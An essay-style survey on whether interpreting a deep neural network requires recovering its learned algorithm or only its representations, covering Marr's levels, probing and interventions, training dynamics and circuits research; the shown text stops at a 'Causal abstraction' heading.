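# Whether interpreting a deep neural network requires a transparent algorithm or only an understanding of its representations and their relations

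## What can be meant by the algorithm, the representations and the levels of a neural network

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. No programmer writes its rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Engineers choose a layout and a procedure for adjusting the network's numbers, then run that procedure over a large set of examples until the outputs are good enough.

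Interpretability is the effort to find out what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Researchers disagree about whether a finished interpretation must give a step-by-step algorithm that a person can read, or whether it is enough to know what the network's internal states stand for and how they relate to one another. The dispute is hard to follow because "algorithm", "representation" and "level" each have more than one meaning.

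### A network with one hidden unit

The units of a network form layers. Each unit produces a number, its activation, and the activations of a layer form a vector. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight (the strength of the connection), adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers.

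Exclusive-or is a classic small task in which the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed two networks that do this, each with a single hidden unit. They set the weights of one by hand. Its hidden unit receives both inputs with a weight of 1 and switches on only if their total exceeds 1.5, which requires both inputs to be on. The output unit receives both inputs with a weight of 1 and the hidden unit with a weight of −2, and switches on if the total exceeds 0.5. With one input on, the total is 1, so the output unit switches on. With both on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off.

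They trained the other network, starting from small random weights. For each input pattern, the program compares the output *o* with the target *t* and measures the error with a loss, E = ½ Σ (t − o)². Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, Δw = −η ∂E/∂w, where the learning rate η sets the step size. That derivative had been hard to find for hidden units, which have no target of their own. Rumelhart and his co-authors computed it by passing error signals backward from the output through the connections. After 558 sweeps through the four patterns, the network performed the task correctly, but its hidden unit had a different function.

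| Inputs | Hidden unit, weights set by hand | Hidden unit, weights learned | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | off | on | 0 |
| 0, 1 | off | off | 1 |
| 1, 0 | off | off | 1 |
| 1, 1 | on | off | 0 |

In the trained network, the hidden unit comes on when neither input is on, and it then keeps the output off. The direct connections from the inputs handle the case where both are on. The rule for changing weights and the list of four examples don't contain a detector for "neither", so somebody has to look inside the network to discover that it has one.

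### Senses of "transparent algorithm"

A call for a transparent algorithm may concern the learning algorithm, the rule that adjusts the weights (here, gradient descent). It may instead concern the learned algorithm, the sequence of steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output, described more abstractly than its weights. For the trained network above, those steps would roughly be to answer 0 if neither input is on, answer 0 if both are, and otherwise answer 1. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a philosophical framework for explainable AI, distinguishes the program a trained system executes from the learning algorithm that developed it. There are two corresponding kinds of opacity. Training opacity is experts' inability to say how the data produced the weights, and inference opacity is their inability to say why the trained network gives a certain output for a certain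 input.

A company can publish a network's source code and every weight, and the network can have a textbook learning algorithm, while nobody can state the algorithm it has learned. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) grants that revealing all of a network's operations and parameters gives a perfectly complete explanation, but this fails as an interpretation because people cannot take it in. The paper's example is ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million learned parameters that performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) applies "black box" to any model whose operations people cannot easily interpret by inspecting it, not just to models that a company keeps behind an interface.

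The best-known attempt to sort out transparency cuts the matter differently. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three kinds:

- Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time.
- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when one node of a decision tree means "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
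- Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution.

The last name is confusing because Lipton's algorithmic transparency does not concern the learned algorithm. None of the three notions quite covers the learned algorithm. The exclusive-or network is simulatable, but a reader could work through its four cases without noticing the "neither" detector. Lipton also denied that simple-looking models automatically count as transparent. No one can simulate a linear model with enough inputs, and its weights can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or weak immunity.

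He added that humans have none of these forms of transparency. People still give explanations of their decisions that others find useful, though these explanations probably don't describe how the brain produced the decision. So anyone who requires one of the three for all understanding has to accept that people don't meet the requirement either. This is a fair argument against requiring transparency in every case, but it doesn't show that a human sort of explanation would be enough for a network, whose errors may be quite unlike a person's.

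### Processing and representation

Gilpin and her co-authors drew another distinction, which is closer to the disagreement among interpretability researchers. An explanation of a network's processing shows why a particular input led to a particular output. They compare it to a program's execution trace, the step-by-step record of what the program did on one run. An explanation of a network's representations shows what information the network contains, which they compare to a program's data structures, the lists and tables that hold the data it works on.

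For the input 1, 1, the trace of the trained exclusive-or network shows the hidden unit staying off, the direct connections lowering the output unit's total, and an output of 0. The data-structure account is that the hidden unit stands for "neither input is on". Because an algorithm covers all inputs, a collection of single-input traces can help us work out the learned algorithm but does not yet state it. Davies and Khakzar's version of the split handles this better. They define semantic interpretation as asking which properties a network represents and uses, and algorithmic interpretation as asking which operations it performs over those representations, so under these definitions the algorithm presupposes the representations.

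A network also has a relational structure, which is the pattern of similarities and differences among its representations, regardless of which units carry them. Rumelhart and his colleagues observed that a network without hidden units tends to give similar outputs to similar inputs. Such a network cannot compute exclusive-or, because the patterns that overlap least, 00 and 11, need the same output. Adding a hidden unit that detects when both inputs are on gives each pair of inputs a third number, which changes the similarities among the patterns enough for a single weighted sum to separate them correctly.

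### Two tests for a representation

Machine learning practitioners informally call almost any vector between input and output a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, considers this usage too loose to explain anything. Under a stricter usage, a pattern of activations counts as a representation only if it passes two tests.

One requirement is decodability, meaning that the content can be read out of the activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple model trained to do the reading. An experimenter runs sentences through a language model, records the activations at some layer, and trains the probe to predict, say, whether each word is a noun or a verb. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) writes the network's state at layer *l* for input *x* as f_l(x), and the probe as a function g that maps this state to a guess about the property *z*. Training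 the probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between state and property, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty, or entropy H, of the other.

A probe may score well simply because it has memorised which words are nouns. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard precaution, a control task that gives words random labels to measure how much a probe achieves by memory alone. Even when memorisation doesn't explain the score, the result shows only that the information is available to the network, not that the network uses it.

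The other test is causal effect. It requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to internal activations or weights, made to see what they cause. The two exclusive-or networks illustrate a good result. Suppose an experimenter holds the hidden unit off in each. The hand-set network loses its "both on" detector, so it outputs 1 for the input 1, 1 and computes plain "or". The trained network now outputs 1 for the input 0, 0 as well, so it computes "not both". The effects differ, but each is what one would predict from the unit's content.

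Experimenters have applied both tests to BERT, a 2018 language model. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), they first confirmed that they could decode grammatical number (singular or plural) from its activations, then erased this information at different layers and measured how well the model still made verbs agree with their subjects. The same review includes a further condition from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that a representation must be capable of being wrong. If pushing the activations towards the correct reading improves performance, that is evidence the model had been misrepresenting the sentence.

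The two tests have given different results in practice. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches, or tokens) trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that covered the objects, but replacing the activations there had no effect on the answer. In middle layers, replacing the object tokens' activations changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A researcher using only probes would have located the count in the wrong place, while one using only interventions would have found the tokens that matter without knowing whether they carried the count or some intermediate signal.

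On Yetman's own definition, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He offers these conditions as jointly sufficient but not strictly necessary. His example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets but not the ink, because only the streets matter to how its owner gets around. Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature likewise requires that its activation both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it.

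### Marr's levels, applied to training and to the trained network

The term "level" comes from David Marr, a vision scientist who argued in 1982 that an information-processing system needs explaining in three ways. His example, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) retell for interpretability researchers, is a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register performs addition. Marr also wanted to know why addition is the right operation, and part of the answer is that the order in which goods reach the till should not change the bill. At the level of representation and algorithm, the register might use decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and with decimals it adds the least significant digits first and carries. At the implementation level, one machine uses cogs and another uses silicon.

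Marr put representation and algorithm on the same level, the middle of his three. Much of the dispute over which of the two an interpretation needs is therefore about that one level, and appealing to Marr won't settle it.

There is also the matter of what the levels are levels *of*. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, applied them to methods for building systems. Their first case was DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. Its computational level is to choose actions that maximise reward, its algorithmic level is Q-learning (a learning algorithm), and its implementation level takes in the network architecture and the optimiser. Davies and Khakzar object that this leaves untouched what the trained network represents and which algorithm it has learned. They apply the levels to the trained network instead. The exclusive-or example accommodates both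 readings:

| Level | The training | The trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Make the error over the four patterns small | Output 1 when exactly one input is on |
| Representation and algorithm | Gradient descent, with error signals passed backward | Detect "neither on" and answer 0; answer 0 if both are on; otherwise answer 1 |
| Implementation | Layout, starting weights, learning rate, software | The particular weights and biases |

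Filling in the right-hand column requires some interpretation of the network. Davies and Khakzar point out that without it, one can only call the activation vectors "the representations" and the whole calculation "the algorithm", which is true of every network and so gives no information about any particular one.

Hamrick and Mohamed wanted the levels to stop people arguing at cross purposes. In their example, a critic complains that DQN doesn't really know what a ball or a paddle is. One defender replies that its goal was to get reward, not to learn about objects. Another takes the complaint to be about DQN's convolutional network and discusses whether that kind of network is suited to representing objects. But the critic may have been asking whether the trained player has internal states that stand for the ball. We could test this with probes and interventions on the network. A system trained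 only for reward could have acquired such states, and we can't tell from its goal or architecture whether it did.

The word "algorithm" can refer to the procedure that trains a language model, which is gradient descent on text, or to the steps the trained model takes to answer a question. Someone who says the algorithm is known and someone who says nobody knows it can both be right, if the first means the training procedure and the second means the trained model's steps.

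Keeping to the right-hand column doesn't remove every ambiguity. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks trained to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face. It argues that much of the confusion over whether such networks share a solution comes from comparisons that mix levels. Yet it places its own "abstract algorithm" at Marr's computational level, where others would expect only a statement of the task. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Hamrick and Mohamed also mention a proposal by Tomaso Poggio, who had worked with Marr, to add learning to the scheme as a separate level.

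With the terms separated, there are four main positions on what an interpretation of a deep network requires:

- Understanding comes from the training procedure: the learning algorithm together with the architecture, the objective, the data and the starting weights.
- An interpretation has to recover the learned algorithm, the steps by which the trained network gets from input to output.
- It is enough to know what the network represents and how those representations relate to one another, even if nobody can write the algorithm down.
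- No single level is required in general, because the question somebody is asking, and the purpose behind it, determine which description will answer it.

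## The case for understanding a network through its training

The program that researchers run to train a neural network is a short, exact description of where the network came from. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that people can understand this program far better than the network it produces. They wrote mainly to persuade neuroscientists to study how brains learn, but their argument rests on artificial networks.

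### Short code and millions of weights

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that will learn to recognise objects. The code specifies an architecture, a loss and a learning rule, and students on a deep learning course learn what each does. After training, the network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who could explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

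Their conclusion about training also depends on the premise that understanding requires a compact description, which people can communicate and vary to build something new. They present this premise as the experience of machine learning practitioners, and allow that somebody might find a way to reason about systems without such a description.

They then compare tic-tac-toe with Go to argue that a network trained on a hard task probably has no compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has more than 10^(10^48) possible games. Counting only plausible games, with 800 moves and 100 options per move, still gives 10^1600, and a rule that excluded half of them would leave practically as many. Go also has what they call a heavy tail of rules, meaning that however many a player has learned, within reason, the remaining ones still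 carry a lot of information about how to play better. People have long tried to distil the game into instructional books, largely without success. A short summary of a strong Go network would therefore probably describe a much weaker player.

The heavy tail matters more here than the number of games. Nim, in which players take counters from heaps, can have any number of positions, yet its winning strategy can be stated in a sentence. Go is conjectured to have no such strategy, since many people have tried to find one and failed.

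Some evidence also came directly from networks. Researchers had tried to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, but could not readily get below about 100,000 free parameters, and nobody could read the compressed versions. Even networks that recognise handwritten digits had proved hard to translate into a readable form.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of the information in a network comes from the world, which is full of particulars. In their example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of this follows from a general principle, and people know similar facts about roughly 30,000 categories of object. A system that performs as well as a person has to store such facts somewhere, so its description can't be short.

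They conclude that we should divide the description into principles and data. The principles are the architecture, loss, learning rule and optimisation method, which fit into small equations. The data are everything else, and nobody can communicate them in a useful way. The principles are also more useful to know. Somebody who received an ImageNet network without knowing how it was trained could do little with it beyond the task it already performs, whereas somebody who knows the training recipe can change that recipe.

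Vision researchers have changed what a network relies on by changing its training. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, reviews experiments that vary a network's data, architecture or training and compare the result with biological vision. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture more than people do. One group reduced this tendency by training on pictures that kept the shapes but varied the textures, without having to find the weights responsible.

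I think the argument has two gaps, one about the data and one about how much an interpretation has to cover.

The 100 lines of code determine the trained network only in combination with a million photographs and the random starting weights. Once we count the photographs, the training procedure is no more compact than the weights. Lillicrap and Kording accept this, and claim only that we understand how such networks come about. But that understanding covers a whole class of networks, since the same code produces a classifier of birds or tumours depending on the photographs.

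Lillicrap and Kording also ask for a compact description that could perform the network's whole task. An interpreter often wants to explain only part of what the network does, such as how it makes a verb agree with its subject. A network that stores thousands of facts about balloons may still use a short procedure for agreement. Lillicrap and Kording mention the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which keeps the gaze steady while the head moves, as a case where good models exist because the relevant part of the world is simple. Their argument leaves open how much of a large network can be described this simply and how much depends on a large store of facts.

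### The analogy with a gas

Physics seems to offer a counterexample. Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, yet temperature and pressure describe the gas well enough to predict its behavior accurately and control it. Many neuroscientists expect brains to have a similar middle level of description, and one could expect the same of artificial networks.

Lillicrap and Kording reply that a gas is simpler than a brain. Its atoms are all alike, any two could change places without consequence, and each retains traces of its past only briefly. A brain cell may be unique, and its connections reflect events going back to the animal's birth. Averaging, which loses nothing important in a gas, would therefore discard what individual brain cells have learned. They add that a compact model of the computation could not work in an environment that nobody can describe compactly.

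They do allow that a lossy middle-level description may be useful. For example, a rough model of how the brain computes eye movements could still help predict them. This is a large concession, because many interpretability researchers would be content with descriptions that leave things out, as long as the descriptions predict what the network will do.

### Which of the 2019 claims no longer hold

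Lillicrap and Kording said their conclusion held "for the moment", and they thought someone might one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Several of their remarks about the field are now out of date.

- They wrote that, beyond gesturing at the weights and elementary operations, nobody could say how a network reaches its outputs. As a general statement this is false today. Barez and colleagues list several cases in which researchers have found circuits, connected sets of components that together carry out part of a computation. Attribution graphs now trace some of a language model's steps on a single prompt.
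- They wrote that no intermediate description was on offer. Features and circuits now provide a candidate. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters by using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary.
- They wrote that practitioners used analyses of activations almost exclusively to find faults in the training process. Researchers now also use internal analysis to steer models, edit what they know and monitor them. This is not quite the same as improving a network's performance on its task, which Lillicrap and Kording considered a long way off.

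Their broader claim has held up better. They said nobody familiar with the methods of 2019 would claim a good understanding of GPT-2, an early language model. People have since explained parts of its behaviour, but nobody has a short account of the whole model. Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

### Structures left over from training

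Even a perfect account of the trained network might leave out why its parts are there. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, made this argument in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She begins with the old European belief that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was showing hospitality to an honoured guest. That story fitted what people saw well enough, and only an account of how the behaviour evolved showed that the bird was being tricked.

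Saphra thinks interpretability researchers run the same risk when they examine only the final state of a model. A structure in the model may have lost the function it once had, like the human tailbone. It may depend on something that developed earlier, as a complex eye depends on simple light sensing. It may also be a side effect that never had a use. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she adapted a famous line about biology: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent."

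Her main example concerns class-selective neurons, units in an image classifier that respond strongly to one category, such as cats. It's tempting to conclude that the network recognises cats by means of its cat neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need them. They measured each unit's selectivity as

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

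where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then added a term to the loss that penalised selectivity throughout training. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection of photographs, this raised test accuracy by over 2%. In another network, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 at a cost of only 2%.

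This shows that the networks didn't need selective units, but it doesn't explain why they normally acquire them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues followed a larger network, ResNet-50, through its training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the data). In the early and intermediate layers, it fell over the next three to five epochs and settled at a lower level. Switching off the most selective units reduced accuracy more early in training than later, although the effect was unclear in one group of layers. Penalising selectivity from the start made the trained network significantly worse, while penalising it from epoch 5 made little difference.

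These selective units seem to help the network start learning and then remain after it no longer needs them. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the units serve as crude shortcuts while the network still behaves almost like a linear one, but they don't know how the shortcuts help later learning. This is in some tension with the earlier result, because Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity from the start of training and one of their networks improved. The studies used different networks and data, and either could account for the difference. In the final layers of ResNet-50, selective units stayed important throughout training, which makes sense because those layers determine the predicted class.

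Ranadive and colleagues switched off selective units and randomly chosen ones in the finished network and compared the damage. This was enough to tell that the selective units mattered less, without looking at the training history. A leftover structure that does nothing should fail the causal test for a representation, even if a probe can read a category from it. But they could not tell from the finished network that the selective units had once been important. The example therefore supports Saphra's claim about why a structure exists better than it supports any claim that we need the history to know what the network does now.

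She replies that causal tests on finished networks can mislead. Suppose that switching off a neuron ruins a model's French. The neuron may be part of how the model produces French, or it may interact strongly with so many other components that disturbing it causes widespread damage. If the neuron is responsible for the ability, we would expect the two to appear at about the same time in training. In one kind of language model, she and her collaborators saw an internal structure form just before the model rapidly improved on difficult points of grammar. Such timing is still correlational, and in her essay for The Gradient she accepts that causal claims require interventions. She also accepts that researchers can establish some things from the finished model, such as which properties activate a neuron. In practice, she proposes only that anyone who analyses a trained model should repeat the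 analysis on several versions saved during training.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) applies this idea to features extracted with sparse autoencoders. It tracks what each feature responds to and how it influences the model's predictions over the course of training. It reports that some features form early, keep their identity and end up carrying a disproportionate share of the model's representational load. It also reports that researchers cannot distinguish these features from the others using a single snapshot of the model. If so, a feature's history matters for heavily used features as well as for leftovers.

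In *Position*, which Saphra co-wrote, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into a research programme. They complain that most circuit studies examine one model, often at one point in training. Researchers who find a circuit in the smallest GPT-2 usually don't know whether it also exists in the next size up, or in a model that started from different random weights. An account of training could apply to every model that the training produces. They propose to judge such an account by whether people can use it to predict a property before a run finishes, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want.

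Developers routinely forecast a model's overall loss from its size and computing budget. Researchers have also made some progress in predicting what a model will memorise, for which partly trained versions of the model are a better guide than smaller, fully trained models. But Biderman and colleagues don't regard successful prediction as enough. Someone could fit a curve to past training runs and extend it without knowing what drives the trend.

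### A network whose training predicts its representations

The strongest support for this position would be a network whose representations we could derive from its training without examining it. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out the mathematics for a simple class of networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013) and applied it to the learning of concepts in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018).

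A deep linear network omits the fixed function that units normally apply to the weighted sum of their inputs, so each layer only multiplies and adds. With one hidden layer, its output is ŷ = W²W¹x, where x is the input and W¹ and W² are tables of weights (the superscripts are labels, not powers). A network with the single table W = W²W¹ would give the same outputs. The hidden layer doesn't expand what the network can compute, but it changes how the network learns.

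In the 2018 paper's small example, the inputs are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the network has to predict properties such as "can move", "can fly" and "has petals". The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, splits the correlations between items and properties into independent patterns called modes. One mode separates the animals from the plants, another the bird from the fish, and another the flower from the tree. Each mode has a strength *s*, which is greater when its distinction explains more of the data, so the animal-plant mode is stronger than the bird-fish mode.

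For each mode, let *a* be the strength of the connection from the input to the hidden layer and *b* the strength from the hidden layer to the output. The network has learned the mode when *ab* = *s*. Under gradient descent with a small learning rate,

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is a time constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. Each connection grows at a rate proportional to the other, so when both are tiny, almost nothing happens. If they start out equal, their product u = ab obeys

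τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

and the solution, starting from a small value u₀, is

u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

This is an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau, a rapid rise and then a levelling off at *s*. The time needed to go from a small starting value ε to within ε of *s* is approximately

t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

Learning time falls as 1/s, apart from the slowly changing logarithm. With ε = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 takes about 2.07τ to learn and a mode of strength 2 takes about 3.80τ, or 1.83 times as long. The ratio would be exactly 2 without the logarithm.

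The formula also gives the hidden representations. An item's coordinate along each mode is √u(t) multiplied by its fixed position on that mode, so we can calculate how far apart any two items are at any time. In the table below, we set the strength of the animal–plant mode to 4 and the strengths of the bird–fish and flower–tree modes to 2 each.

| Time | Animal–plant mode, u | Bird–fish mode, u | Squared distance, canary to salmon | Squared distance, canary to oak |
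|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1.04τ | 2.00 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2.06 |
| 2.07τ | 4.00 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| 3.80τ | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |

At 1.04τ, the network has half learned the difference between animals and plants, but it still represents a canary and a salmon as nearly the same thing, and only separates them later. We can derive this from the statistics of the data and the learning rule, without looking at any hidden units. The theory predicts the relational structure of the network, but not what each hidden unit will represent, because the hidden layer can rotate, which changes the activations of individual units but keeps every distance between representations the same.

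The stages depend on the hidden layer. In a network that has no hidden layer and starts from zero, each mode follows s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so strong and weak modes all reach half their final strength at the same time, 0.69τ. Both networks end up computing the same function, so nobody could recover their different training histories from their final inputs and outputs.

The derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs and a convenient set of starting weights. Saxe and colleagues checked the resulting formula against simulations that started from small random weights and against an ordinary nonlinear network, using 32 items with 1,000 properties arranged in a five-level tree. The formula matched both reasonably well, though they warned that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem. They point to an earlier nonlinear network that also separated animals from plants first,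 then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

This is a success for the study of training, but the prediction is compact because the data are compact. Four items and a few properties give a handful of modes that a person can name. No one has a comparable list for a million photographs or a trillion words, and Lillicrap and Kording would say that no short one exists.

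### Learning mechanics

Lillicrap and Kording assumed that researchers understand how training works. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, share their enthusiasm for studying training but disagree that it is understood. They write that practitioners still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error. Researchers can inspect the architecture, data, task and learning rule, and can record every weight and gradient, but these parts interact in ways too complicated to follow, so reading the training code isn't enough to understand what it does. Lillicrap and Kording had made the same complaint about the complexity of trained networks.

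Simon and colleagues claim that a theory of training is nevertheless emerging. They call it learning mechanics, and they want it to start from first principles and make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute. They offer five lines of evidence:

- Researchers have solved some simplified cases exactly, including deep linear networks.
- Networks become easier to analyse in certain limits, such as infinitely many units per layer, much as the ideal gas law comes from assuming infinitely many particles.
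- Some overall measurements follow simple laws. Test loss falls as a power of model size, data and computing. Under plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, the curvature of the loss typically rises until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. With η = 0.01, that is 200.
- Researchers can separate the effects of some training settings, so that a learning rate tuned on a small model also works on a much wider one.
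- Different architectures and datasets often give rise to similar behaviour and similar representations, which suggests a common cause.

The work on limits bears most directly on interpretation, because it shows that a single number in the training procedure can predict whether there are learned representations to find. Very wide networks can learn in a "lazy" or a "rich" way, depending on how their designers scale the output. In one experiment, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network with three. When the experimenters multiplied its output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions used by the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. In the lazy limit, the hidden representations stay almost as they were at random initialisation, so searching them for learned features would be pointless.

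Simon and colleagues also use the comparison with gases. I don't think this contradicts Lillicrap and Kording's reply, because they were objecting to the idea of a compact model that could perform the network's task. Simon and colleagues mostly aim to predict coarse statistics, such as the average loss, which can follow simple laws even when every unit has learned something different.

They also don't propose to replace the study of trained networks. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability, the search for the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour, to biology. A theory of training could test assumptions that interpretability researchers usually take on trust, for example, that features correspond to directions in activation space or that only a few are active at once. It could also explain why particular mechanisms form. In return, interpretability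 researchers supply phenomena for the theory to explain, such as the wave-like features that networks develop when they learn modular arithmetic.

But Simon and colleagues expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and they list a formal definition of "feature" among the field's open problems. The laws they cite are also incomplete, since nobody can yet reliably calculate from the data and architecture how fast a realistic model's loss will fall as the model grows. We can name the four-item network's modes in advance and derive when each will appear, but somebody still has to examine a trained language model to find out what its directions represent.

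## The case for recovering the algorithm a trained network runs

Researchers can know what a network's directions represent without knowing how the network uses them. In a task psychologists use to test relational reasoning, for example, a network receives two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. Suppose researchers find one representation for "the first pair matches" and another for "the second pair matches", and that when both pairs match, altering either representation changes the answer to no. They still would not know how the network combines the two representations to reach its answer.

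Suppose a network must output "yes" when the items match in both of two pairs or in neither, and it represents whether each pair matches. It might compare the two representations, which is correct, or it might output "yes" only when both pairs match. These procedures use the same representations and give different outputs only when neither pair matches. If nobody has tested such an input, we can predict the output only by knowing how the network combines the representations. Advocates of recovering the learned algorithm think real networks are usually in this position, because they receive far more inputs than anyone can test.

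### Circuits and the life sciences

The circuits programme is the best-known attempt to find such steps. In 2020, Chris Olah and his colleagues proposed in the online journal Distill to study trained networks empirically, as biologists study organisms. They look for features and then follow the weights between them to find circuits. Kästner and Crook defend this approach philosophically in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that once a network is complex enough, researchers should look for its mechanisms, meaning the parts that matter to a behaviour, what each does, and how they work together.

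Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The Distill team grouped the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families by what they respond to, and found one that responds to curves. Then they traced its connections back to the input. Although the circuit has about 50,000 parameters, one sentence can describe its steps: simple edge filters feed rough line detectors, which feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors.

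The team also used synthetic curves of varying colour and fill to rule out the possibility that the neurons respond only to particular curved objects. One member then built a copy of the circuit by setting its weights by hand, and the copy responded to the same images in much the same way as the original. Someone who knew only that certain neurons respond to curves could not have built it. However, this is one ability in the early layers of one network, and people already have a clear idea of what a curve is.

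Kästner and Crook contrast this kind of work with methods that explain single outputs, such as highlighting the parts of an input that mattered most. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classifies an apple as a phone when the apple has a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label shows that it mattered, but not why. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, and knowing this makes the error easy to predict. This is a good argument for looking inside a network, but a weaker one for requiring an algorithm, because the explanation rests mostly on what those neurons represent. The curve circuit is better evidence for the algorithmic position.

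One objection is that large models such as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, are too complex for researchers to recover their algorithms. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers don't need to examine each parameter, since the same patterns recur throughout a model and fairly abstract descriptions are often enough. They also accept that the work is expensive and may be worthwhile only where mistakes are serious. They therefore argue for knowing the algorithm's steps at a useful level of abstraction, without requiring an account of everything the network does.

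### Why a full trace is a poor explanation

We can already list every step a network computes, so an interpretation must do more than that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the complete record of a network's calculation on an input the straightforward explanation. It amounts to a formal proof that the input gives the output. They consider it a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Gilpin et al. objected to a full list of ResNet's operations on similar grounds.

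Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. We understand a pendulum when an equation and its starting position let us work out where it will be at any time, without a list of observations. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. A good explanation has to use regularities that people can grasp and that carry over to new cases. For a network, they think this means describing computations over the representations it has learned, in enough detail that someone could turn the description into a working program.

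The program must also resemble the network internally. An explanation has what they call behavioural faithfulness if its outputs match the network's. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate states closely match the network's activations at each layer. In the task with two pairs, a program that counts the matching pairs and answers yes if the count is even would always be right. So would a network that compares two yes-or-no judgements. The program would be a behaviourally faithful explanation of that network but would describe the wrong steps.

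Their definition of a mechanistic explanation has four conditions. The explanation must concern the network itself, rather than a larger system built around it, such as a chatbot with search tools. It must also refer to things that exist in the network, give an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and be refutable by experiment. A list of representations doesn't meet the third condition, because it leaves gaps between one representation and the next.

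This sets a high standard, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that every network can meet it in terms that people understand. A network might depend on concepts that nobody can translate into human ones. They call the opposite view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and say that mechanistic interpretability depends on at least a weak version of it, but they present it as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true.

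### Causal abstraction

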